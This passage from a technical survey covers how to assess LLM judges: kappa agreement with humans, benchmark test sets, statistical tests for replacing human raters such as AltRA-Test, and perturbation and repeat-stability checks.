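Kappa is often above 0.7 when judges and people apply a specific rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared kappa for 10 of them. The values ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. The highest was for judging the quality of medical images. Agreement was usually lower on open-ended or subjective tasks, such as rating counselling replies. The median may be too high, because researchers who find poor agreement have less reason to publish it.

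Some results are higher still. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.907 between an LLM judge and human experts.

In Huang and colleagues' first check, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.71 with six annotators, compared with 0.76 between the annotators themselves. A second check, with 20 replies per rule, shows how much agreement depends on the rule:

| Rule against | Between people | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
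|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal information | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Expressing emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Prolonging the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| All nine rules together | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

All three LLM judges did much worse than people at deciding whether praise goes beyond what a message deserves, which takes more judgement than spotting that a chatbot has claimed to own a dog. A rule can therefore be clear enough for people to agree on but still hard for an LLM judge to apply.

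Claude had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had revised the rules until its verdicts matched their own reading. The other two judges got the same rules, which had not been tuned for them. The annotators also came from the research group, so outsiders might agree less with Claude.

### Why the figures differ so much

Many Arena votes have no right answer. Suppose 65% of visitors would prefer answer A to answer B. A judge that always picks the more popular answer would agree with only 65% of the votes, and two random visitors would agree with each other 54.5% of the time. Under this simple model, a kappa of 0.2 between people limits even a judge that always picks the more popular answer to a kappa of about 0.45. JudgeArena's judges are well below that limit, so noisy votes explain part of their low agreement but probably not all of it.

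Agreement is easier when two answers differ greatly in quality. That probably helped GPT-4 reach 85% agreement with experts in the study by Zheng and colleagues, which compared six models ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports 72–83% agreement between voters and experts on battles that paired GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models. Voters gave GPT-4 Turbo a win rate of 76% against GPT-3.5, and one expert gave it 82.5%. If these rates were simple shares of votes with no ties, the voters and that expert would agree about 67% of the time by chance.

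Measured agreement also depends on how ties are handled. Arena voters can choose A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. A judge that has to pick a winner will disagree with every "tie" or "both are bad" vote unless the analyst excludes those votes.

Different groups of raters can also look for different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with two sets of human ratings for the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was 0.43–0.61 with three experts but only 0.03–0.07 with five crowd workers. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's scores did, and using a judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The two groups seem to have rated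 different qualities, so an agreement figure means little without a description of the raters.

A judge's measured agreement with the same experts depends on how researchers combine the experts' labels. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority on only 51%. When experts disagree, matching any one of them is easier than matching the majority.

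A judge's overall agreement with people can also hide poor agreement on difficult items when most items are easy. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks by how much the human raters agreed. The share with low agreement ranged from 3% to 50%, so overall scores from different benchmarks can reflect different mixes of clear and disputed items. Reporting the judge's agreement separately for each kind of item makes benchmarks easier to compare.

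### Shared test sets for judges

A team can also test a judge on items whose correct verdict doesn't depend on a vote. The three test sets below are common choices.

| Test set | What the judge sees | What makes an answer the right choice | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | an instruction and two answers | it follows the instruction, while the other only looks good | 50% |
| JudgeBench | a hard question and two answers | it is correct, while the other is wrong | 50% |
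| RewardBench 2 | a prompt and, usually, four answers | the designers intended it to be the best | 25% |

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar in 2023 from 419 hand-picked pairs of answers. In some pairs, the answer that breaks the instruction has a more engaging tone. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Han and colleagues report that many strong judges did only slightly better than guessing on it when it came out in 2024.

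*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) uses new prompts from people instead of prompts from existing tests, which lowers the risk of contamination. Its 1,824 items cover topics including factuality, maths and safety. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* lists it as not yet saturated.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives recent results for some open models on 70% of the items from each set:

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2, best of four | RewardBench 2, in pairs |
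|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 76.4% | 97.6% | 87.6% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.5% | 86.8% | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 77.8% | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Skywork-Reward-V2-8B is a reward model. Its lead may be partly misleading, because Land and Bikel suspected contamination or excessive tuning in an 8B model from the same series.

*RewardEval*, apparently an earlier version of the RewardBench 2 paper, reports that models score about 20 points lower on its new test set than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop probably comes from the format, because picking the best of four answers is harder than picking the better of two. When the same items are scored in pairs, Qwen3-32B scores only about 4 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

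There is less evidence for the newest models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6 picked the best answer for 75 of 100 RewardBench 2 prompts, with a confidence interval of about 66% to 82%. Because the sample was small and the researchers warn that the test was not the official evaluation, the result doesn't show that GPT-6 is worse than Skywork's model.

Training a model specifically to judge doesn't guarantee that it will judge well either. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialized judges did not consistently beat general models on JudgeBench and three other test sets. One specialized judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, scored 79% on RewardBench but only 56% on JudgeBench.

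A judge that does well on these sets may still predict people's preferences poorly. Lushtaku and colleagues chose Skywork-Critic-70B because it was the best fine-tuned judge in the JudgeBench paper, yet it agreed least with Arena voters of all the judges they tested. It is an older model, which may explain part of this. But JudgeBench rewards finding the correct answer, while Arena voters may choose an answer for its tone, length or layout. A team should therefore pick the test that matches what its judge will do.

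## Deciding whether a judge can replace a human rater

An agreement score doesn't settle whether an LLM judge can replace human raters. Individual raters also disagree with the majority, so a judge that matches the majority on 74% of answers could be as good as any of the raters or much worse. Researchers often rely on the judge alone once its agreement reaches a threshold they have chosen, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), but there is no standard threshold.

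A better test is to compare the judge with a person doing the same job, measuring both in the same way. Suppose raters label answers as good or bad, are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Two raters agree on 68% of answers, but a rater agrees with the majority of three others on 74%, because the majority makes fewer mistakes. A judge that is no better than a rater would also match the majority 74% of the time, and comparing this with the 68% agreement between two raters would make the judge look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* reports that apparent advantages for LLM judges disappeared once the human baseline was measured in the same way and the selection of items was controlled for. People then led overall on all three of its benchmarks.

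### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same answers, usually 50 to 100 of them, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each answer, measure how closely the judge's label matches the labels of the remaining raters, and do the same for the rater left out. With categories, this is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. With grades, it depends on the distance between the grades.
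3. Record +1 if the rater is closer to the others, −1 if the judge is closer, and 0 if they tie.
4. Average these differences, and use a t-test to check whether the average is clearly below a margin, which allows for the judge being cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The test statistic for one rater is

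t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where *d* is the mean difference, ε is the margin, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of answers. Suppose a team compares a judge with one rater on 100 answers. The judge is closer to the others on about 13, the rater is closer on about 11, and they tie on the rest. The mean difference is −0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. With a margin of 0.10,

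t = (−0.02 − 0.10) / (0.5 / √100) = −2.4

If the rater's true advantage were 0.10, a result this low would occur less than 1% of the time. But without the margin, *t* would be only −0.4, which is hardly any evidence that the judge is better than the rater.

The correction for multiple tests lowers the p-value needed for a win. With three raters, the cut-offs are 0.0091 for the smallest p-value, 0.0182 for the second and 0.0273 for the third. If one p-value meets its cut-off, all smaller ones count as wins too. A *t* of −2.4 gives a p-value just above 0.0091, so it would not count as a win alone. If the judge did about as well against a second rater, both results would count, and two wins out of three are enough to pass.

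Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.20 for experts, because replacing an expert saves more money. With the expert margin, 100 answers and the same standard deviation, a judge could pass even if each of three experts beat it by ten answers. The researchers accept any margin that a team can justify, but the choice often decides the result. When they varied the margin, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. A team should therefore choose the margin before it sees the scores.

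### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models from 2024: two versions of Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The last two couldn't process images, so only four models took the image tasks. These are the results with a basic prompt:

| Task | Raters | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
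| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions (images) | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
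| Descriptions of tangram shapes (images) | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| Comparing chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

The two tasks that every model failed, MT-Bench and SummEval, are typical jobs for an LLM judge. Two models passed on SummEval when four worked examples were added to the prompt, but no model passed on MT-Bench with any prompt. Newer models do better. In a 2026 rerun on SummEval with a stricter margin of 0.10, 6 of 11 models passed with their best prompts.

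A single result for a whole task can hide large differences between criteria. On the skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether the border was irregular. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. A team that needs a judge for several criteria should test it on each one separately.

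The basic version of the test can also pass a poor judge when one label is very common. On SummEval, experts gave 89% of summaries the top grade for consistency. A judge that always gave the top grade would tie with the left-out expert on nearly every summary, and the test's margin would then let it pass. Mistral 7B gave similarly skewed grades and passed on this criterion, although its grades across the whole dataset correlated only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to answers with rare labels, which makes such a judge much less likely to pass.

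### Testing the group's agreement instead

The alternative annotator test runs a separate t-test for each rater, so each rater has to label enough answers. Crowd workers often label only a few. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), for example, 288 people judged ten pairs each, and the number of wins was uninformative. The researchers instead reported the advantage probability, which is how often the judge matches the other raters at least as well as the person left out. In the example with 100 answers, it would be about 0.89, since ties count in the judge's favour. The advantage probability is useful for comparing judges, but it has no pass mark.

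Another approach is to put the judge into a group of raters and check whether the group's agreement changes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) calls its version the Statistical Turing Test. The test replaces each rater in turn with the model, calculates Krippendorff's alpha for each new group, and resamples the items to estimate the uncertainty. The model passes if the average alpha is neither clearly higher nor clearly lower than that of the all-human group. The allowed difference is the gap in alpha between two separate human groups, multiplied by a fraction that the researchers choose.

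He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on the truthfulness of political statements. It passed on the films (p = 0.004) but failed on the statements (p = 0.155). They attribute the failure to the difficulty of fact-checking and to the model's tendency to avoid the labels "true" and "false". But including the model didn't lower the average agreement on the statements, which was 0.098 among people alone and 0.100 with the model.

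More likely, the model failed because the test couldn't measure much there. The raters barely agreed with each other, and replacing one of 43 people hardly changes the group's alpha. Random labels also failed, but their p-value of 0.092 was closer to passing than the model's.

### AltRA-Test

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest of the three tests. The team includes all three designers of the alternative annotator test. AltRA-Test doesn't require a record of who gave which label, so it also works when every answer has different raters. Eleven of the 20 datasets in the paper don't meet the requirements of the earlier tests.

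AltRA-Test draws a bootstrap sample of the answers and picks three human labels for each. It calculates the agreement between these labels, usually as Krippendorff's alpha. Then it replaces one of the three with the judge's label and recalculates the agreement. It repeats this several hundred times. The judge passes if agreement falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much people disagree. For three labels per answer, the default is

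margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

With human agreement of 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so agreement has to stay above 0.56. SummEval happens to have this level of agreement. Here are four judges' results on it, each with its best prompt:

| Judge | Average agreement after the swap | 5th percentile of change plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | +0.05 | pass |
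| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 | +0.01 | pass |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.58 | −0.02 | fail |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.56 | −0.05 | fail |

Flash-Lite's average is within the margin, but the judge fails because too many of the repetitions fall outside it. More labelled answers would reduce this uncertainty. Omar and colleagues found that a judge that would pass with 300 labelled answers often passes with about 100.

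They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every kind of data, so there were 201 model-dataset pairings. With the default prompt, which has the judge reason before answering, 71 pairings passed (35%). With each judge's best prompt, 95 passed (47%).

Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the judge. Every judge passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including one on persuasiveness and one on hate speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of 20 datasets. Gemma 3 12B, the best open model, passed on 8 of 17, the same number as GPT-5.6 Terra.

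In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, adding the judge raised agreement above the human level. In those cases, the judge may be a better choice than another rater from the same pool.

### How the three tests compare

| | Alternative annotator test | Statistical Turing Test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to hold | the judge matches the other raters about as well as the person it replaces | agreement neither rises nor falls much | agreement doesn't fall much |
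| Same raters across answers | needed | needed, in two groups | not needed |
| Minimum raters per answer | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Recommended number of answers | 50–100 | at least 80 | at least 100 |
| Margin | 0.10 to 0.20, by type of rater | a fraction of the gap between two human groups | 10% of human disagreement |

The Statistical Turing Test can fail a judge that makes fewer mistakes than people, because such a judge will usually raise agreement. This is reasonable for a study of human variation, but not for a team that wants accurate labels.

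Omar and colleagues compared the tests in simulations, where they knew the right label for every item and could make the judge more or less accurate than the simulated people. For a fair comparison, they used a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test that doesn't penalize higher agreement. AltRA-Test accepted more of the better judges than either of the other tests at settings that kept wrong passes below 5%. At its default margin, it accepted 88% of them with 100 items and 98% with 200. The simulated raters are simpler than real ones, although AltRA-Test still outperformed the other tests when each rater had a personal bias.

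The results are less clear on real data. On nine datasets where both tests could run, AltRA-Test and the older alternative annotator test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. AltRA-Test passed 44 judges and the older test passed 42, so some of that agreement is chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.44. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test passed nine judges and the older test passed none. On SummEval, Qwen3-8B beat all three experts in the older test but failed AltRA-Test, where it lowered agreement from 0.60 to 0.51. There is no way to tell which verdicts are right without correct labels.

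CIFAR-10H contains photos of ten kinds of objects and animals with known correct labels, and people label them correctly 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues used it to try AltRA-Test on 45 combinations of judge and prompt. Of the nine that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is strong evidence for AltRA-Test on tasks with clear answers, but it may not apply to tasks like judging an essay.

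### Matching a rater is not the same as being right

All three tests use people as the standard, so a judge can pass by sharing the raters' preference for a confident wrong answer. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect such shared errors. In their simulations, sharing a bias with people didn't help inaccurate judges pass AltRA-Test, which passed only 2% of them. When only the people were biased, AltRA-Test still passed 2%, while the older test passed 18%.

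Weak raters cause a similar problem, because a mediocre judge can beat them. Calderon and colleagues admit that someone could pick poor raters on purpose and their test couldn't prevent it. They recommend using experts where possible and publishing the raters' backgrounds, their labels and how often they agreed.

The tests also compare the judge with one person, while many teams use the majority label from three raters. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority label is right about 90% of the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time could pass as a substitute for any one of them, but a team that replaced all three with it would get about twice as many wrong labels.

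A pass may not carry over to other kinds of answers either. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, used a version of the alternative annotator test for tasks with a single trusted expert, which compares how well the judge and other graders match that expert. GPT-5.4-mini won against 60% of the graders on solutions written by people but against none on solutions written by language models. These figures are rough because there were only five graders, but the result on model-written solutions is the relevant one for a team that evaluates language models.

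Nor does a pass show that the judge ranks models correctly, since its mistakes may still fall mainly on one model.

### When a minority disagrees

An LLM judge can agree with most human raters and still miss a view held by a minority of them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Two of them agreed well, with an alpha of 0.76, but the third interpreted one point differently. None of the 26 LLM judges matched the third examiner's interpretation. Replacing that examiner with one of these judges would probably raise agreement and look like an improvement, even though the regulations don't settle which interpretation is right.

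Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two groups of raters. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed, but when that group dominated, judges that followed the smaller one rarely passed, even if they made fewer mistakes than people. Omar and colleagues consider this acceptable when a team wants one label per answer, and they offer two variants for teams that want to represent different views.

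The first variant runs the test separately within each group. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and the researchers divided them into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra each failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups. All of these failures were narrow, and a judge tested 13 times is more likely to fail at least once by chance, so the failures justify collecting more labels from those groups before rejecting the judge.

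The second variant also fails judges that raise agreement too much, as the Statistical Turing Test does. This variant needs far more data. In simulations, it passed only 36% of judges that were exactly as accurate as people when there were 200 items, and 52% when there were 300.

Calderon and colleagues suggest other adjustments, such as giving more weight to answers that a single rater flagged as offensive. A team has to decide for itself whose view deserves the extra weight. None of these variants deals with rating indeterminacy, where one person finds several labels reasonable but can record only one.

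### Trying many prompts

The 95 passes in Omar and colleagues' study include every pairing in which at least one of up to five prompts passed. Trying several prompts gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. If a judge had a 5% chance of wrongly passing with each prompt and the results were independent, its chance of wrongly passing at least once in five attempts would be 23%. The real figure is probably lower, because prompts for the same judge tend to produce similar labels. But the paper's proof that wrong passes stay at or below 5% assumes that the team chose the prompt without looking at the test answers.

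Some of the increase from 71 to 95 passes is probably real, since prompts affect how well a judge works. A majority vote over three prompts, applied to every pairing, gave 83.

The gap is larger in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for student answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed the alternative annotator test on 90 of 103 grading criteria (87%), but only 2,423 of the 5,787 combinations passed (42%). The 87% reflects the best of about 56 combinations per criterion, so the 42% is a better guide to what a team could expect from a combination picked at random.

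The remedy is to choose the judge's model and prompt on one set of labelled answers and run the test once on another. This takes more labelling, since a final test with three raters and 100 answers needs 300 labels by itself.

### When people barely agree

A judge can't preserve agreement that doesn't exist. AltRA-Test's margin also grows as people agree less. When human agreement is 0.05, the margin is 0.095, nearly twice the agreement itself. Omar and colleagues simulated a judge that gave random labels to see when this becomes a problem:

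| Human agreement (alpha) | How often a random judge passed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | never |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 6–12% |
| Below 0.05 | 62–92% |

They therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their own datasets fall below this threshold, most of which record people's preferences among generated images, voices or videos. On one, a set of speech-quality ratings with human agreement of 0.05, all seven audio judges passed with their best prompts. Some of the 95 passes are therefore weak evidence that the judge is good.

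Agreement among LLM judges can hide their disagreement with human raters. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, three LLM judges agreed with each other much more than three people did on how comprehensive an analysis was, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. Yet each judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the human one, but the human average is itself noisy because the three people agreed so little.

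Arena votes are also doubtful for the same reason, since voters and JudgeArena's developers agreed with a kappa of only 0.2. The votes also need more labels for the same pairs before any of the three tests can run on them.

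## Testing a judge by altering the answers it grades

A perturbation test changes an answer in a known way and checks how the judge's score responds. The score should fall if the change damages the answer and stay the same if it alters only the form. This test needs few or no human labels, whereas testing whether a judge can replace a human rater requires at least three people who have labelled the same answers.

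### One note, five versions

Suppose a model sums up a conversation between a doctor and a patient as "Dry cough for 3 weeks. Temperature 37.1°C. Plan: chest X-ray, review in 7 days." A judge compares this note with the conversation and gives it 9 out of 10 for accuracy. The table shows invented grades from the same judge for five versions of the note:

| Change | New version | The grade should | Judge's grade |
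|---|---|---|---|
| None | the same note again | stay at 9 | 9 |
| Layout | the same words, with a blank line after each sentence | stay at 9 | 7 |
| Paraphrase | "Three-week history of dry cough. Temp 37.1°C. Will X-ray chest and see again in a week." | stay at 9 | 9 |
| Small error | the temperature becomes 37.9°C | fall | 9 |
| Serious error | the cough has lasted 3 months, and the plan is "no tests, no review" | fall further | 4 |

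The judge passes three tests and fails two because it penalized the blank lines and missed the wrong temperature. The method takes little human effort because nobody had to decide whether the original note deserved a 9. For the same reason, it can't detect a judge that gives every note two points too many.

Grading each version once isn't enough, however. If the judge sometimes gives the unchanged note a 7, the drop in score after adding the blank lines may be due to chance.

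### Planted errors in clinical notes

Dejl and Pearson used EvalSense on a task like this one. Six open models wrote notes from 120 conversations between doctors and patients, and prompts then told a model to alter the notes at three levels:

1. Rephrase the note and keep every fact.
2. Make small changes to the test results, symptoms, history and treatment plan.
3. Make large changes that could alter how a doctor interprets the note.

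They tried 13 scoring methods and measured how closely each one's scores followed the level of damage. These are some of the results:

| Method | How it works | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval with Gemma 3 27B, detailed prompt | LLM judge | 0.999 |
| G-Eval with Llama 3.1 8B, detailed prompt | LLM judge | 0.995 |
| QAGS, three-way answers | a model asks questions about the note and checks the answers | 0.982 |
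| G-Eval with Qwen3 14B, detailed prompt | LLM judge | 0.924 |
| BERTScore | compares numerical representations of the words | 0.431 |
| ROUGE-1 | counts shared words | 0.323 |
| ROUGE-2 | counts shared word pairs | 0.049 |

ROUGE probably did badly because the harmless first level can change more words than the harmful second level. Rephrasing a sentence breaks up many word pairs, while changing a temperature to a wrong one breaks up only one or two.

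The gap between judges and word counts is convincing, but the 0.999 correlation is less impressive than it looks. Three levels have only six possible orders, so random guessing would get the right one a sixth of the time. The levels are also far apart, and averaging over 120 notes would hide a lot of noise in individual grades. Correlation ignores the size of the drop in scores. A judge whose average scores were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 would have a perfect correlation, even though it barely penalized notes that could mislead a doctor. A harder test would use more levels and add one small error at a time.

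Dejl and Pearson then used these results to decide which scoring methods to trust, because the methods disagreed about which model wrote the best notes. The top method, which used Gemma 3 27B as judge, ranked the two Gemma models highest, while the Qwen judge ranked Qwen3 14B first. A perturbation test that only compares versions of the same note can't detect whether a judge favours models from its own family. But both QAGS methods, which run on Llama, also favoured the Gemma models, so self-preference is unlikely to fully explain the Gemma judge's ranking.

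### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit from RAND, a US non-profit research organization, that tests judges with more kinds of change. The label-flip test rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict reverses. Other tests paraphrase, lengthen or shorten the answer, or resubmit it unchanged. RAND's *Reliability Tests* lists three formatting tests, which add blank lines, extra spaces within sentences, or indentation.

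Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges. Persuade contains school essays graded from 1 to 6, while for HarmBench and FORTRESS the judge mostly gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply is harmful.

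| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged repeat | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Formatting, average of three tests | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer answer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter answer | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Label flip | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes disrupt judges more than paraphrases do. Their results on Persuade and HarmBench fit that conclusion, but on FORTRESS paraphrases were more disruptive. On Persuade, the judges also did slightly worse on unchanged essays than on reformatted ones, so there is no sign that formatting caused the judges' low scores there.

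A judge with stable scores can still fail these tests, because the harness checks whether its score matches an expected score. In the repeat test on Persuade, Claude's grades correlated at 0.94 with the expected grades but were off by 0.9 points on average. That looks more like consistent harshness or leniency than randomness.

The samples are also tiny. The paper reports 10 items for each of these three benchmarks, although HarmBench scores such as 53.33% imply 15. If a judge passes 6 of 10 items, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate runs from about 31% to 83%.

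The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, has transcripts of AI agents that receive harmful requests. The researchers made 16 transcripts that break the rubric and 16 that satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, correctly graded 11 of the transcripts that break the rubric and 15 of those that satisfy it. Gemini correctly graded 14 and 12. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. Llama 4 Maverick did best or tied for best on three of them and cost the least, but it matched only 53% of the expected scores on Persuade.

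### How often a judge repeats its verdict

A judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. Many evaluators expect identical verdicts at this setting. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this by running four judges ten times each on one cloud platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. On the comparisons where Gemini's verdict varied, it changed about 40% of the time. The cause may be small rounding differences that depend on which other requests the servers process at the same time, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

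Changes in single verdicts often cancel out in the total. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged Arena-Hard judge moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge re-scored three models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of answers got the same score every time, and each model's total varied by less than 0.2 points out of 100.

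Gemini's top-ranked models also stayed the same in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. But the top three or top five models chosen by each of the two Sonnet judges changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. One run from a stable judge may be enough for a team that only needs a ranking, but a team that acts on single verdicts needs several runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five.

Much of the trouble with LLM judges arises when two answers are nearly tied. According to *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), judges often pick a winner even when their own average grades for the two answers barely differ.

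Repeating the calls makes a score more consistent but not more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 2,377 student essays at least three times each, with hypotheses fixed in advance. One call, or the average of two, was enough for a consistent score, but the judges still differed in harshness by up to 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Newer versions of the same models also differed from older ones by up to 133 points. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five version changes, so a team that uses a hosted judge could run this check regularly.

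Nor can repeats reveal a consistent bias, as Stanford's *Reliability* points out. A judge that always chooses the first answer repeats itself perfectly.

### Steady judges that miss the damage

Repeats on unchanged answers give perturbation tests a baseline. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, built a tool that measures this baseline first. It then alters the answers, the users' questions, the judge's prompt or the rubric. These are some of its results for two newer judges and one small older one, with alterations by the model Kimi K3:

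| Task | Judge | Verdict changed on a repeat | Changed after a harmless edit | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench grades | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| MT-Bench grades | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| MT-Bench grades | Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |
| Marking GSM8K answers | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| Marking GSM8K answers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
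| Marking GSM8K answers | Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

On MT-Bench, Gemma looks like the most reliable judge if you ignore the last column. It rarely changes its grade, even when the answer gets worse. A team needs to test a judge with both harmless and damaging edits, because a judge that gave every answer an 8 would pass every test of the first kind and fail every test of the second.

Reordering the rubric's criteria affected DeepSeek more than any other harmless edit on MT-Bench. It changed 15.9% of the grades and lowered one answer's average grade from 9.5 to 2.0. DeepSeek also missed every formatting violation planted in the answers.

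The detection rates for MT-Bench are probably a little too high. Hassell and colleagues' example audit counts a one-point drop in score as stable after a harmless edit but as a detection after a damaging one, so random drops can count as detections.

Detection rates also depend on which model damages the answers. On GSM8K, DeepSeek detected 48.6% of the damaging alterations made by Qwen 3.8 Max, compared with 67.6% of those made by Kimi K3. Across all the tests, switching the model that made the alterations shifted detection by an average of 7.5 points but hardly affected the results for harmless edits. Detection rates are therefore comparable only between judges that graded the same altered answers.

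### Separating instability from disagreement

A judge's grades can differ from human grades because the judge is erratic or because it consistently applies a different standard. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to distinguish these two causes. They alter the judge's prompt instead of the answer, by adding typos or line breaks or by replacing a few words with synonyms.

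Item response theory can model a judge's grades much as it models test results. The chance that an answer gets grade *k* or higher is

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the answer's quality, while β_k and α work like the difficulty and discrimination of a test question. If α is 2 and β for a grade of 4 is 0.5, an answer of quality 1.5 has an 88% chance of getting at least a 4. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β_k, but an answer's quality stays the same across versions.

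The first phase needs no human labels. A judge passes if it meets two conditions:

- **Prompt consistency.** The researchers calculate how much quality varies among answers with the same grade, once for each version of the prompt. The standard deviation of these results, divided by their mean, should be at most 0.10.
- **Marginal reliability.** At least 70% of the variance in estimated quality should reflect differences between answers, with the rest being uncertainty in the estimates.

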